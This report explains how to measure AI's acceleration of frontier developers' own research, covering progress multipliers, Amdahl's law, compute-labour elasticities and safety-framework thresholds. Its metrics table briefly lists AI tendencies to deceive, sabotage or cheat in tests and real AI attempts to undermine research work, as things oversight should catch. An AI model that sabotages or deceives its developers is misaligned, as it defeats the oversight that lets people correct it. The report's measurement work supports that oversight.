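# Metrics for how much AI accelerates a developer's own research

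## What a measure of AI-accelerated research has to capture

Companies that train the most advanced AI models ("developers" in this report) now use those models to write code, monitor experiments and summarise results as they build the next ones. Researchers hand over more of the work with each generation. If this speeds up AI research, more capable models arrive sooner and can then do more of the research themselves, a loop known as recursive self-improvement (RSI). Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures in 2026 on whether research is faster and by how much. "AI research" here means all the research and engineering that goes into building and improving models, including safety work.

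A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and developers measure its use by counting them. Training compute is the computing power used to make a model, and inference compute is the computing power used to run it. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster, rather than only writing a reply.

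### How developers build a model

The most detailed public breakdown of AI R&D work is *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks. The O\*NET entry closest to a researcher at a frontier developer lists tasks so broad that one of them, solving problems "involving computer hardware and software", covers almost the whole job. So Epoch AI made its own list of more than sixty tasks and grouped them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

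Suppose a team suspects that a better filter for training data would improve a model's mathematics. In the *decide* phase, someone judges whether the idea deserves people and compute that other teams also want. In *design*, the team turns the idea into a hypothesis and plans an experiment. In *build*, engineers write the filter and the test code and assemble the dataset. In *run*, they train two small models, one with the filter and one without, while keeping the cluster working and dealing with crashes. In *analyze*, the team compares the two models and works out whether the difference is real. In *communicate*, it writes up the findings and gives the feedback that the next decision depends on. If the result holds up at larger scale, the filter goes into the training run for the main model, but a failure at any step can delay the whole loop.

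Agents now do work across this cycle, but very unevenly. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the tokens from the company's coding agents by Epoch AI's phases. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total. Attendance fell at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

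Agents can use many tokens without completing their tasks. OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that agents finish a task on their own 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing the software that serves finished models. For broader kinds of work, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March may come from a change in what they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

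Ideas still come mostly from people. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, researchers in pre-training (the first and broadest stage of training) credited every central idea to a human, Infobae reports. For GPT-6.2 Astra, its November successor, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. This roughly matches what AI researchers expected two years earlier, when they said in interviews for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

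Epoch AI offers its list as a first attempt. The list is limited because it describes how humans do research now. Agents may not need to write each other memos, for example, and future systems might make progress in ways very different from the current six phases.

### From resources to progress

Research turns resources into better models, and a measure can take hold at any of four points along the way.

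1. **Resources used.** How many agents run, for how long, and how much inference compute they consume. At OpenAI the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, at the list prices that outside customers pay.
2. **Work done.** Code written, experiments run, tasks finished. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026.
3. **Speedup of researchers.** How much faster people get through their work with AI help than they would without it. Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI.
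4. **Speed of AI progress.** How fast the models themselves improve. On a benchmark index, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

OpenAI's November update uses a coarser version of the same order: inputs, process and outputs. The Anthropic figures come from an 11-week investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The Indian Express summarises them in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

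Data on the early links are easy to collect. A developer already meters tokens for billing and capacity planning, and its code repository records every change. But token counts include both the tokens that produce a useful fix and those an agent uses without making progress. Even the record number of experiments at OpenAI is hard to interpret, because the company's available compute also grew considerably over the period. OpenAI acknowledges that the amount of code is easy to gather but hard to interpret, and that measures closer to research progress could be more useful but are complex to develop and validate.

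It is hard to tell how much of a developer's overall progress is due to AI. Benchmark scores can be used to calculate how fast its models improve, and some companies already track how much less compute they need to reach a fixed level of performance. But no one can observe how fast the same models would have improved without AI help, and more chips, better data or a few good hires would also speed up improvement. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI. It could not have reached that judgement from the benchmark index alone.

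The gap between 12 and 1.9 gives a rough idea of how much can change from one link to the next, though it comes partly from different baselines. Staff compared themselves with a world without AI, while METR compared recent progress with the rate before October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already had AI help. The staff figure also rests on informal polls and interviews. Even so, it would be badly wrong to treat the productivity figure as the pace of AI progress, and the figures for agent spending are even further from that pace.

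Benchmarks of research skill are somewhat outside the chain, because they test what a model can do before anyone puts it to work. One of them, CORE-Bench, asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. Such results can give early warning that automation is feasible, but they don't measure how much faster a company's research now goes. Anthropic argues that only evidence from inside developers can do that.

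### Who needs the figures

Developers need these metrics to apply their own safety policies, which set thresholds for automated research that call for stronger safeguards. A threshold is of little use without an agreed way to tell when a company has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic appears to have already passed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Developers also need metrics for more ordinary questions, such as whether human reviewers are keeping up with what AI agents produce.

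Governments have to decide what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and where to set regulatory thresholds. A record of which decisions people still make would help with the question of human involvement much more than a count of agents would.

Forecasters want a better trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI points out that the best-known forecasts of automated research extrapolate whatever is easy to measure. *Situational Awareness* extended a curve of effective compute five years ahead. *AI 2027* extended METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete. Neither curve measures how much of a researcher's job AI has taken over. To measure that, Epoch AI proposes tracking its task list over time and rating each task from 0 (AI not used) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement).

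OpenAI says it publishes its reports because the public cannot have a meaningful say in how AI develops without knowing how fast it is moving inside the companies. It also wants the law to require developers, itself included, to track their progress toward RSI publicly. Because OpenAI sells the coding agents whose usefulness its reports document, readers have some reason to want numbers from other sources as well.

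### Fourteen candidate metrics

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, made the broadest attempt so far to list possible metrics. They wanted to measure how far AI has automated AI research, how fast AI progresses, and whether human oversight keeps up. By oversight they mean both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The table lists their fourteen metrics by type, gives their estimate of how feasible each one is, and marks those they consider relevant to AI progress.

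| Type | Metric | What it records | Feasibility | AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. Research evaluations | AI scores on research tasks | High | ✓ |
| | 2. Human–AI comparisons | AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | ✓ |
| | 3. Oversight red-teaming | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that oversight catches | Low to moderate | |
| | 4. Misalignment evaluations | Tendency to deceive, sabotage or cheat in tests | High | |
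| | 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in compute needed for a fixed performance | Moderate to high | ✓ |
| Survey | 6. Staff views | Self-reported AI use and productivity gains | High | ✓ |
| | 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | |
| Operational | 8. Time allocation | How researchers divide their hours | Moderate | |
| | 9. Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI output, by level of review | Low to moderate | |
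| | 10. Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research work | Low to moderate | |
| Organizational | 11. Headcount and performance | Number of researchers and the spread in their output | Moderate to high | ✓ |
| | 12. Compute distribution | Split of compute between training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Moderate to high | |
| | 13. Capital share | Compute costs as a share of research spending | High | |
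| | 14. Permission lists | Actions AI may take, and the human approval each needs | Moderate to high | |

Only five of the fourteen metrics carry the mark, and most of those five are less closely connected to speed than it suggests. Metrics 1, 2 and 6 carry it mainly because they allow a comparison between safety and capabilities research. If AI helps the pre-training team far more than the safety team, safety may fall behind. Headcount carries it because useful tools could widen the gap between researchers who use them well and those who do not. Compute efficiency is the only metric that Chan and colleagues describe as tracking AI progress directly. If reaching a given benchmark score takes half the compute it took last year, efficiency has doubled. The metric does not measure whether the best attainable score has risen, and it does not separate the contribution of AI from other causes.

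They use several metrics together because none correlates perfectly with automation or its effects, and one metric can offset the weaknesses of another. Capital share, for example, rises when agents replace labour, but it also rises when a developer pays for a bigger training run or when chips get more expensive. The compute distribution can help because it separates spending on inference from spending on training. But it also needs to compare compute used by internal agents with compute used for customer traffic, or ordinary company growth will look like automation. Headcount can be misleading by itself, since human labour may well become more valuable before full automation, and a developer could hire more researchers while its agents take over more of the work.

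Combining metrics does not fix the problem that many of them record automation only after it has happened. Developers would also collect most of the data themselves, and Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention.

On the other hand, companies may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investment. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) observes that they have some incentive to do so. The report came out of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. It found that outsiders depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases, partly because companies shared selectively. Companies also had little incentive to spend resources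 on collecting the data, and the details of how they use AI in research can be commercially sensitive. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, both recent at the time, did little to change this.

More evidence is available now than when CSET's report appeared in January 2026. OpenAI has published two sets of internal measurements, and METR has spent 11 weeks with Anthropic. But OpenAI chose what to measure and publish, and METR's work covers only one developer.

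Better data may not settle the largest disagreement, which is whether progress will be explosive or plateau. Toner and colleagues found that participants on each side could explain away contrary evidence. For example, what one side saw as a bottleneck, the other saw as a source of growth once someone removed it. Both sides still wanted the indicators. Participants generally favoured more transparency but disagreed about whether to make it mandatory, partly because strict legal duties could give company lawyers more say over what developers now tell officials informally.

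## Defining the research speedup factor

The progress multiplier, M, is the usual measure of how much AI speeds up AI progress. It is a developer's rate of AI progress with AI help divided by the rate it would have had without that help. If a company makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in two without AI, M is 2. If AI makes no difference, M is 1. M could fall below 1 if researchers lost more time to faulty AI output than they saved.

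The term comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to that scenario, defines the multiplier as "how much faster AI software improvements are advancing with AI usage than without it". Software here means the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable models, not the chips. M is 5 if the leading AI project would need an estimated five weeks, with no AI newer than 2024, to make the same algorithmic progress it makes in one week with all its current tools.

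The slower project still uses AI models, since nobody can do AI research without them. Its researchers are allowed to run experiments on models, generate training data with them, and distil a large model into a smaller one, but not to use AI to choose experiments, write experiment code or improve the training process.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) renamed the progress multiplier "AI software R&D uplift". The group's 2026 update gives most weight to a narrower quantity, coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimate of coding uplift was 2x. The update also cites a private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI raises the value of all AI research labour by 1.7x. Neither figure is an estimate of M, although all three quantities are called "uplift".

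### Faster tasks, more output and extra labour

Task speedup is how many times faster someone finishes a given task with AI help. It can be far larger than M, the research speedup factor. For example, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a "superhuman coder" that makes the coding part of research about 100 times faster. They guess that M would then be about 5, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to decide what to try next.

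Another problem with task speedup is that AI changes which tasks people do. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened without AI, so the company gained fixes it had previously considered not worth the effort rather than saving four years of engineering.

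METR (2026) tried to avoid this problem in a survey of 349 technical workers by asking how much more value they create with AI, rather than how much longer the same tasks would have taken without it. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have been slow to build by hand. The speedup on that task is large, but the added value may be small if a plain chart would have done nearly as well. In a March poll of 130 research staff, Anthropic instead asked about output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on even without AI, and the median answer was about 4x.

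Output per researcher is a different quantity again. Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a July note, METR (2026) converted this into an estimate of how much more research a researcher gets done, using a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Y is research output, and β is the share of working time spent coding. METR assumed pessimistically that AI adds nothing to the other work, so only the code term changes. If code goes up 8x and researchers spend half their time coding, output rises by 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.83x. With β at 0.25, the same 8x would give only 1.68x. The result therefore depends heavily on β, which a developer would have to measure. It also depends on the assumption that eight times as many lines amount to eight times as much useful code, which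 Anthropic itself doubts. Progress also depends on compute, so even a correct 2.83x would measure the speedup in researchers' work rather than in overall progress.

A count of agents can't stand in for M, because adding labour is different from making it faster. Running thousands of agents is like hiring thousands of assistants, and ten assistants don't finish one experiment in a tenth of the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that if every researcher worked 30 times faster with the same total compute, algorithmic progress would be about 7 times faster. Having 30 times as many researchers as well would multiply that rate by only about 3. These are rough guesses, based partly on small informal polls.

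### A worked example

Progress in AI compounds, so researchers measure it in multiples. Suppose that, without AI help, better methods and data would cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by 3x a year. A model that needs $90 million of compute to train this January would need $30 million next January.

With M = 2, the developer cuts the cost to $30 million by July and by another 3x, to $10 million, in the next six months. The gain over the year is 9x rather than 6x because the two 3x cuts multiply. In general, the gain after a year is 3 to the power of M.

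| M | Gain in compute efficiency after one year | Time to reach the first 3x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 3.7x | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 5.2x | 8 months |
| 2 | 9x | 6 months |

This assumes that the second 3x is as easy to achieve as the first. If ideas get harder to find, a team without AI might manage 3x in its first year and only 2.5x in its second. A team with M = 2 does both years' work in one, so it gains 7.5x. Its researchers still work at twice the pace, but they reach the harder problems sooner.

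In its forecast for *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project implicitly assumed that a lasting 2x uplift would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever. Correcting this mistake and lowering its estimates of near-term uplift together pushed back its forecast for the superhuman coder by about two years.

### Without which AI?

"Without AI help" can mean without any AI, with last year's AI, or with the tools of some fixed year. Suppose a company's tools gave it M = 1.2 last year and M = 1.5 this year, both measured against no AI. Its research is then 1.25 times as fast with this year's tools as with last year's (1.5 divided by 1.2), so the company could truthfully report an acceleration of either 50% or 25%. If its tools improved by another 1.25x every year, it would report 25% each year against the previous year's tools, while M against no AI would rise from 1.5 to about 2.9 in three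 years.

Comparing with no AI at all captures the whole effect, but people have to imagine a way of working that they gave up some time ago. One employee whom Anthropic quotes had not written any code for about five months. Their guess at how fast they would now work without AI is much less reliable than a guess about the tools they used last spring. But comparisons with last year's tools have to be multiplied together to give the total, so an error in one year carries through to all later ones. Measuring against a fixed year, such as the 2024 cut-off in Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, at least keeps the baseline constant.

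It is easy to be careless about the baseline. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an 8x figure for code per engineer, compared with 2024 in one place and with 2021–2025 in another. Code per engineer was flat until 2024 and climbed during 2025, so the two baselines should not give the same multiple.

Estimates of M use the recent trend as a stand-in for research without AI because the trend is the only thing anyone can observe, but the more AI helped in the baseline period, the more they understate its total effect. The AI Futures Project used to make this approximation in its model, treating the present rate of progress as if humans alone had produced it. It dropped the approximation in its 2026 update because it thinks AI now speeds up research by a non-negligible amount, and because keeping it would have made the forecasts too fast.

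Even estimates of uplift for past dates can change. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that uplift was behind the scenario's pace, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate for early 2025 after METR's trial found that AI tools had slowed down experienced open-source programmers. The group's estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. The group still thinks uplift grew a good deal during the year, but says it is very unsure of the absolute level.

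### Compute, headcount and the kind of progress

Both sides of the comparison need the same resources so that the effect of AI can be separated from that of extra chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow almost no growth in compute on either side. The largest training run may grow by about 1%, just enough to try out improved algorithms.

Holding total compute constant also accounts for the compute that agents use. Chips that run agents can't run experiments at the same time, and a company without agents would have used those chips for experiments. An estimate of M will be too high if it assumes the agents run on extra chips.

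Headcount is trickier, because AI may change how many people a company hires. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and would have grown to 1,500, but stays at 1,000 because agents can do the extra work. Kokotajlo and Lifland would compare it with a company of 1,500 unaided researchers, since their baseline includes the hiring that would have happened without automation. Comparing it with 1,000 unaided researchers would give a higher M. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first comes closer to measuring how much sooner advanced models will arrive, which is what most people want to know.

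"Progress" can also mean either algorithmic progress, which excludes the gains from larger training runs, or overall progress, which includes them. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that about half of current progress comes from training compute. If that half continues at the same pace, the multiplier for overall progress is the average of 1 and M. An M of 2 would then make overall progress 1.5 times as fast, and an M of 3 would make it twice as fast.

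Kokotajlo and Lifland had to convert estimates of overall progress into estimates of software progress themselves. In a March 2024 survey, five current or former employees of frontier AI companies imagined having 30 copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of the speedup in overall progress ranged from about 1.5x to 20x and centred on 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to get a figure for software alone, then multiplied by 2.5 because their hypothetical AI researchers would all be as good as the company's best, which brought the estimate to about 24x. The change in what "progress" meant doubled the estimate, though this was less than half of the total increase on a multiplicative scale.

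The same problem comes up with real data. *AI 2027* depicted an uplift of 1.9x by the end of 2026, and METR found the same figure for Anthropic's models, but the two figures measure different things. The scenario's figure compares the rate of software progress with that in a world without post-2024 AI. METR's compares the rate of progress on a benchmark index with the rate before October 2025. If, for illustration, half of the earlier progress came from compute that kept growing on trend, software progress would have to be 2.8 times as fast as before to produce METR's 1.9.

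The value of M also depends on the length of the period measured. A company with M = 3 for one month and 1.2 for the other eleven has an average of 1.35 for the year. Short bursts are quite likely when a new model comes in, because agents can quickly clear a backlog of postponed jobs, but only once. A month is also too short to see much of the effect on finished models, which developers release at irregular intervals.

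The definition stops working for very advanced systems, which might make discoveries that unaided humans would never make. No number of weeks would then be enough, so M would be infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are not sure how to handle this. This problem hardly matters while M is in the low single digits.

### The thresholds in developers' safety policies

Several developers include some version of this number in their safety policies, known as frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since published their own, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

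In version 3.0 of its policy, released in February, Anthropic (2026) set its threshold for AI research at the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This is a speedup factor of M = 2 with a fixed baseline. The doubling has to be sustained, since one fast quarter does not add up to two years of progress. It also has to be attributable to AI, so Anthropic would need to subtract any progress due to extra chips and staff.

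Readers pointed out that the wording was ambiguous, and Anthropic acknowledged this when it clarified the definition in version 3.1. The wording could mean doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers, which are very different thresholds. Staff reported 4x output in the March poll, so Anthropic would meet the productivity threshold even if that figure were adjusted down heavily. Doubling aggregate progress would require an M of about 3 for software alone, if half of progress comes from compute and that half doesn't speed up.

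The aggregate reading requires measuring how fast AI improved between 2018 and 2024, on a scale that still works for today's models. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so this baseline has to come from the field as a whole rather than the company's own records. Few benchmarks from 2018 still distinguish between frontier models.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose other units. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one threshold for acceleration and another for automation.

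| Threshold | Baseline | Unit | What the developer would have to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI progress in 2018–2024 | Two years of progress in one | The old rate, the new rate on the same scale, and how much of the difference AI caused |
| OpenAI, High | OpenAI researchers in 2024 | Labour: the equivalent of a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher | How much such an assistant adds, and whether AI adds as much |
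| OpenAI, Critical | OpenAI's progress in 2024 | Time: a new model generation in one fifth of the time, kept up for several months | What counts as a generation, how long each one takes, and whether AI caused the change |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Historical rates of AI progress | A substantial acceleration, with no figure attached | The historical rate, and how much faster is "substantial" |

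OpenAI's High level is about extra labour, so a company could reach it while M is still close to 1. Its Critical level is about speed. If compute supplies half of progress and stays on trend, a fivefold acceleration of whole model generations would require an M of about 9 for software. A superhuman research agent would also meet the Critical level, regardless of the pace of progress. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold is the least precise, because two assessors with identical data could disagree about whether the company had crossed it.

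Google DeepMind's automation threshold applies to AI that can fully do the work of any of its AI research teams at a comparable cost. Such a threshold can miss a large speedup, because a company could reach M = 2 with people still choosing every project. METR raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially well before it could do all of it.

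## Why faster tasks do not mean equally faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other 20 choosing experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. AI makes the coding 10 times faster but doesn't speed up the rest. The same work now takes 22 hours, 2 for coding and 20 for everything else. The researcher is about 1.8 times as fast, although the simple average of the two speedups (10x and 1x) is 5.5x.

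This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer. If a share p of the original time becomes s times faster, the work takes p/s + (1 − p) of the time it used to take, so:

overall speedup = 1 / (p/s + 1 − p)

In this example, the overall speedup is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8x. With more than two tasks, you divide each task's share of the original time by its speedup, add up the results, and divide 1 by the total.

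Even if coding took no time, the other 20 hours would remain, so the researcher could be at most twice as fast. The LessWrong essay *AI's most important number has never been measured* applies this to all knowledge work. If a fifth of the work has to stay human, the maximum speedup is 5x, and if a tenth does, it is 10x. But the published estimates of that fraction come from studies of how people spend their time now, and researchers who spend ten hours a week in meetings may not need all ten.

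### Which hours to use as weights

A developer could ask its researchers how much faster AI has made each task and what share of their time the task takes. The second question is ambiguous because the share shrinks as the task gets faster. Suppose coding took 20 of 40 hours before AI, and now takes 2 of 22 hours for the same work. Its share has fallen from 50% to 9%. Amdahl's formula for the overall speedup requires the old share, which gives 1.8x. Using the new share by mistake gives only 1.09x.

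The new shares give the correct speedup in an ordinary weighted average, since 9% of 10 plus 91% of 1 is 1.8. But the old shares give 5.5x in the same kind of average. A developer could therefore report 1.09x, 1.8x or 5.5x for the same researcher, depending on which shares it used and how it averaged the speedups.

In practice, the researcher keeps working after the 22 hours. If she fills the rest of the week with the same mix of work, she spends under 4 hours of the week coding and over 36 on everything else. Her work has shifted towards tasks AI does badly, which is one reason developers now talk about human review as a bottleneck. Further improvements to coding tools also help her less than earlier ones did. Going from 10x to 100x on coding would raise her overall speedup from 1.8x to 2.0x, while doubling the speed of everything else instead would raise it to 3.3x.

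Chan and colleagues warn that automation metrics can miss bottlenecks. AI could do nearly all of the research while a single human activity, such as setting the research direction, still held back progress. For example, if 95% of the work became 100 times faster and people did the remaining 5% at the old speed, the research as a whole would be about 17 times faster. Speeding up the last 5% by the same factor would make the whole 100 times faster, but the share of work automated would rise by only five percentage points.

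Economists call tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In Jones and Tonetti's model of the whole American economy, automation speeds up growth, but so gradually that output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. The weak links are the tasks left to human labour, which improves slowly. The 4% isn't a forecast for AI research, because an AI company is a much narrower case and does most of its work on computers.

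Alternatively, the researcher might keep spending 20 hours a week on code. She would write ten times as much code and do the same amount of everything else. Without AI, that output would have taken 220 hours instead of 40, or 5.5 times as long. But, as with Anthropic's 800 error fixes, she would never have done most of that work without AI. If she chose the new mix because it was more useful, the gain in value is between 1.8x and 5.5x. The Cobb-Douglas formula that METR used for Anthropic's code figures would put it at 3.2x.

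### Compute as a second input

Research needs chips for experiments as well as people's hours. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, who guessed that the programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". If that is right, and if ten times as much of both compute and labour would make it ten times faster, then ten times as much labour alone would make it only about twice as fast. This is one person's guess, but many AI researchers also think they are short of compute.

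Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. The usual choice here has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research effort, K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, whether human or AI. Each is scaled to equal 1 today. The elasticity σ measures how easily labour can substitute for compute. If σ is low, ten times as many researchers on the same cluster spend most of their time waiting for it. If σ is high, they compensate for limited compute by designing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping bad ones early. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas, here R = √(KL).

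The table shows what happens to research effort when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10x labour | 100x labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.7 | 2.4x | 3.7x | 5x |
| 0.83 | 2.8x | 6.0x | 32x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | No limit |

The first row follows the arithmetic of Amdahl's law, with compute in place of the tasks that AI doesn't speed up. Whenever σ is below 1, there is a ceiling, though it may be very high. The rows are fairly close together at 10x labour and very far apart at 100x, so a developer can't learn much from modest speedups about what would happen with large ones.

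The equal weights are also an assumption. If compute had a weight of two thirds, the ceiling in the first row would be 1.5x instead of 2x. Every ceiling is also relative to today's mix of people and chips. A company with the same chips but only one researcher could define its own starting point as K = 1 and L = 1, and the formula would then imply that no amount of extra talent could more than double its progress. That is absurd, so the ceilings should not be treated as fixed limits.

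### The dispute over the elasticity

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that automating AI research alone probably wouldn't accelerate AI progress dramatically. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used 0.7, an estimate from American manufacturing. With that value, they wrote, an acceleration driven by software alone would die out before efficiency improved tenfold. They also noted that decades of better software libraries, and more recently AI coding tools, had automated much of research programming without causing explosive progress.

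Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI companies directly. They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and inferred how replaceable an input is from how companies respond to changes in its relative price. If wages rise 10% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by increasing compute per employee by more than 10%, then σ is above 1.

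Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at 2.58, which would make it easy to substitute one for the other. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, which have become much bigger. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they got −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The two estimates differ because raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

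Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if it did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven others, calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, nearly the reverse of the press report.

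Tom Davidson replied to Erdil and Barnett in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of σ for other industries imply that, with a fixed supply of chips, AI software progress could speed up by at most 2 to 100 times, depending on the estimate. Davidson finds a limit below 10 times implausible because an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could do so much to improve experiments and optimise every part of the system. He thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

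He distrusts the borrowed estimates for several reasons. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automated research could change it by factors of thousands. They measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips, so the supply of experiments isn't really fixed.

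A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count. Davidson responds that the world's capacity to run them has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is a good argument against an elasticity near zero, but a weaker one against 0.7, because research labour grew enormously over the same period and could have made up for the shortage. Davidson gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year.

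Training runs may be a bottleneck too. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a tiny training run and 26 times as efficient in one 30 times larger. If many improvements help more in larger runs, researchers with a fixed number of chips will get less out of their ideas, however fast they produce them. But the experiments were far smaller than real training runs, and Ho considers the evidence for the bottleneck suggestive but shaky.

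### Diminishing returns

More research effort also doesn't produce proportionally more progress. Whitfill and Wu write the rate of improvement in algorithms as:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × R^λ

A is the current quality of the algorithms, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work and is below 1 when parallel efforts overlap, a problem that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls "stepping on toes". With λ = 0.7, for example, doubling research effort makes progress 1.6 times as fast, and multiplying it by 3.2 makes progress 2.2 times as fast. The penalty could be larger for thousands of agents that start from the same model, since they may well try the same ideas.

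The exponent φ describes how discoveries affect later ones. When it is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in many industries, where research effort rose while productivity per researcher fell. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites their finding but notes that progress can still accelerate if people work in parallel, share methods and build on earlier results quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty.

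These exponents affect M, the progress multiplier, in different ways. Duplication lowers it immediately, whereas harder problems slow the aided and unaided company alike.

### Can the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This requires much more than M being above 1. Progress at a company with an M of 2 could still slow as soon as the company stopped buying chips.

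In their model, better algorithms lead to more capable models, which add research effort, which leads to better algorithms. The strength of each step is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in the input. The loop sustains itself if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

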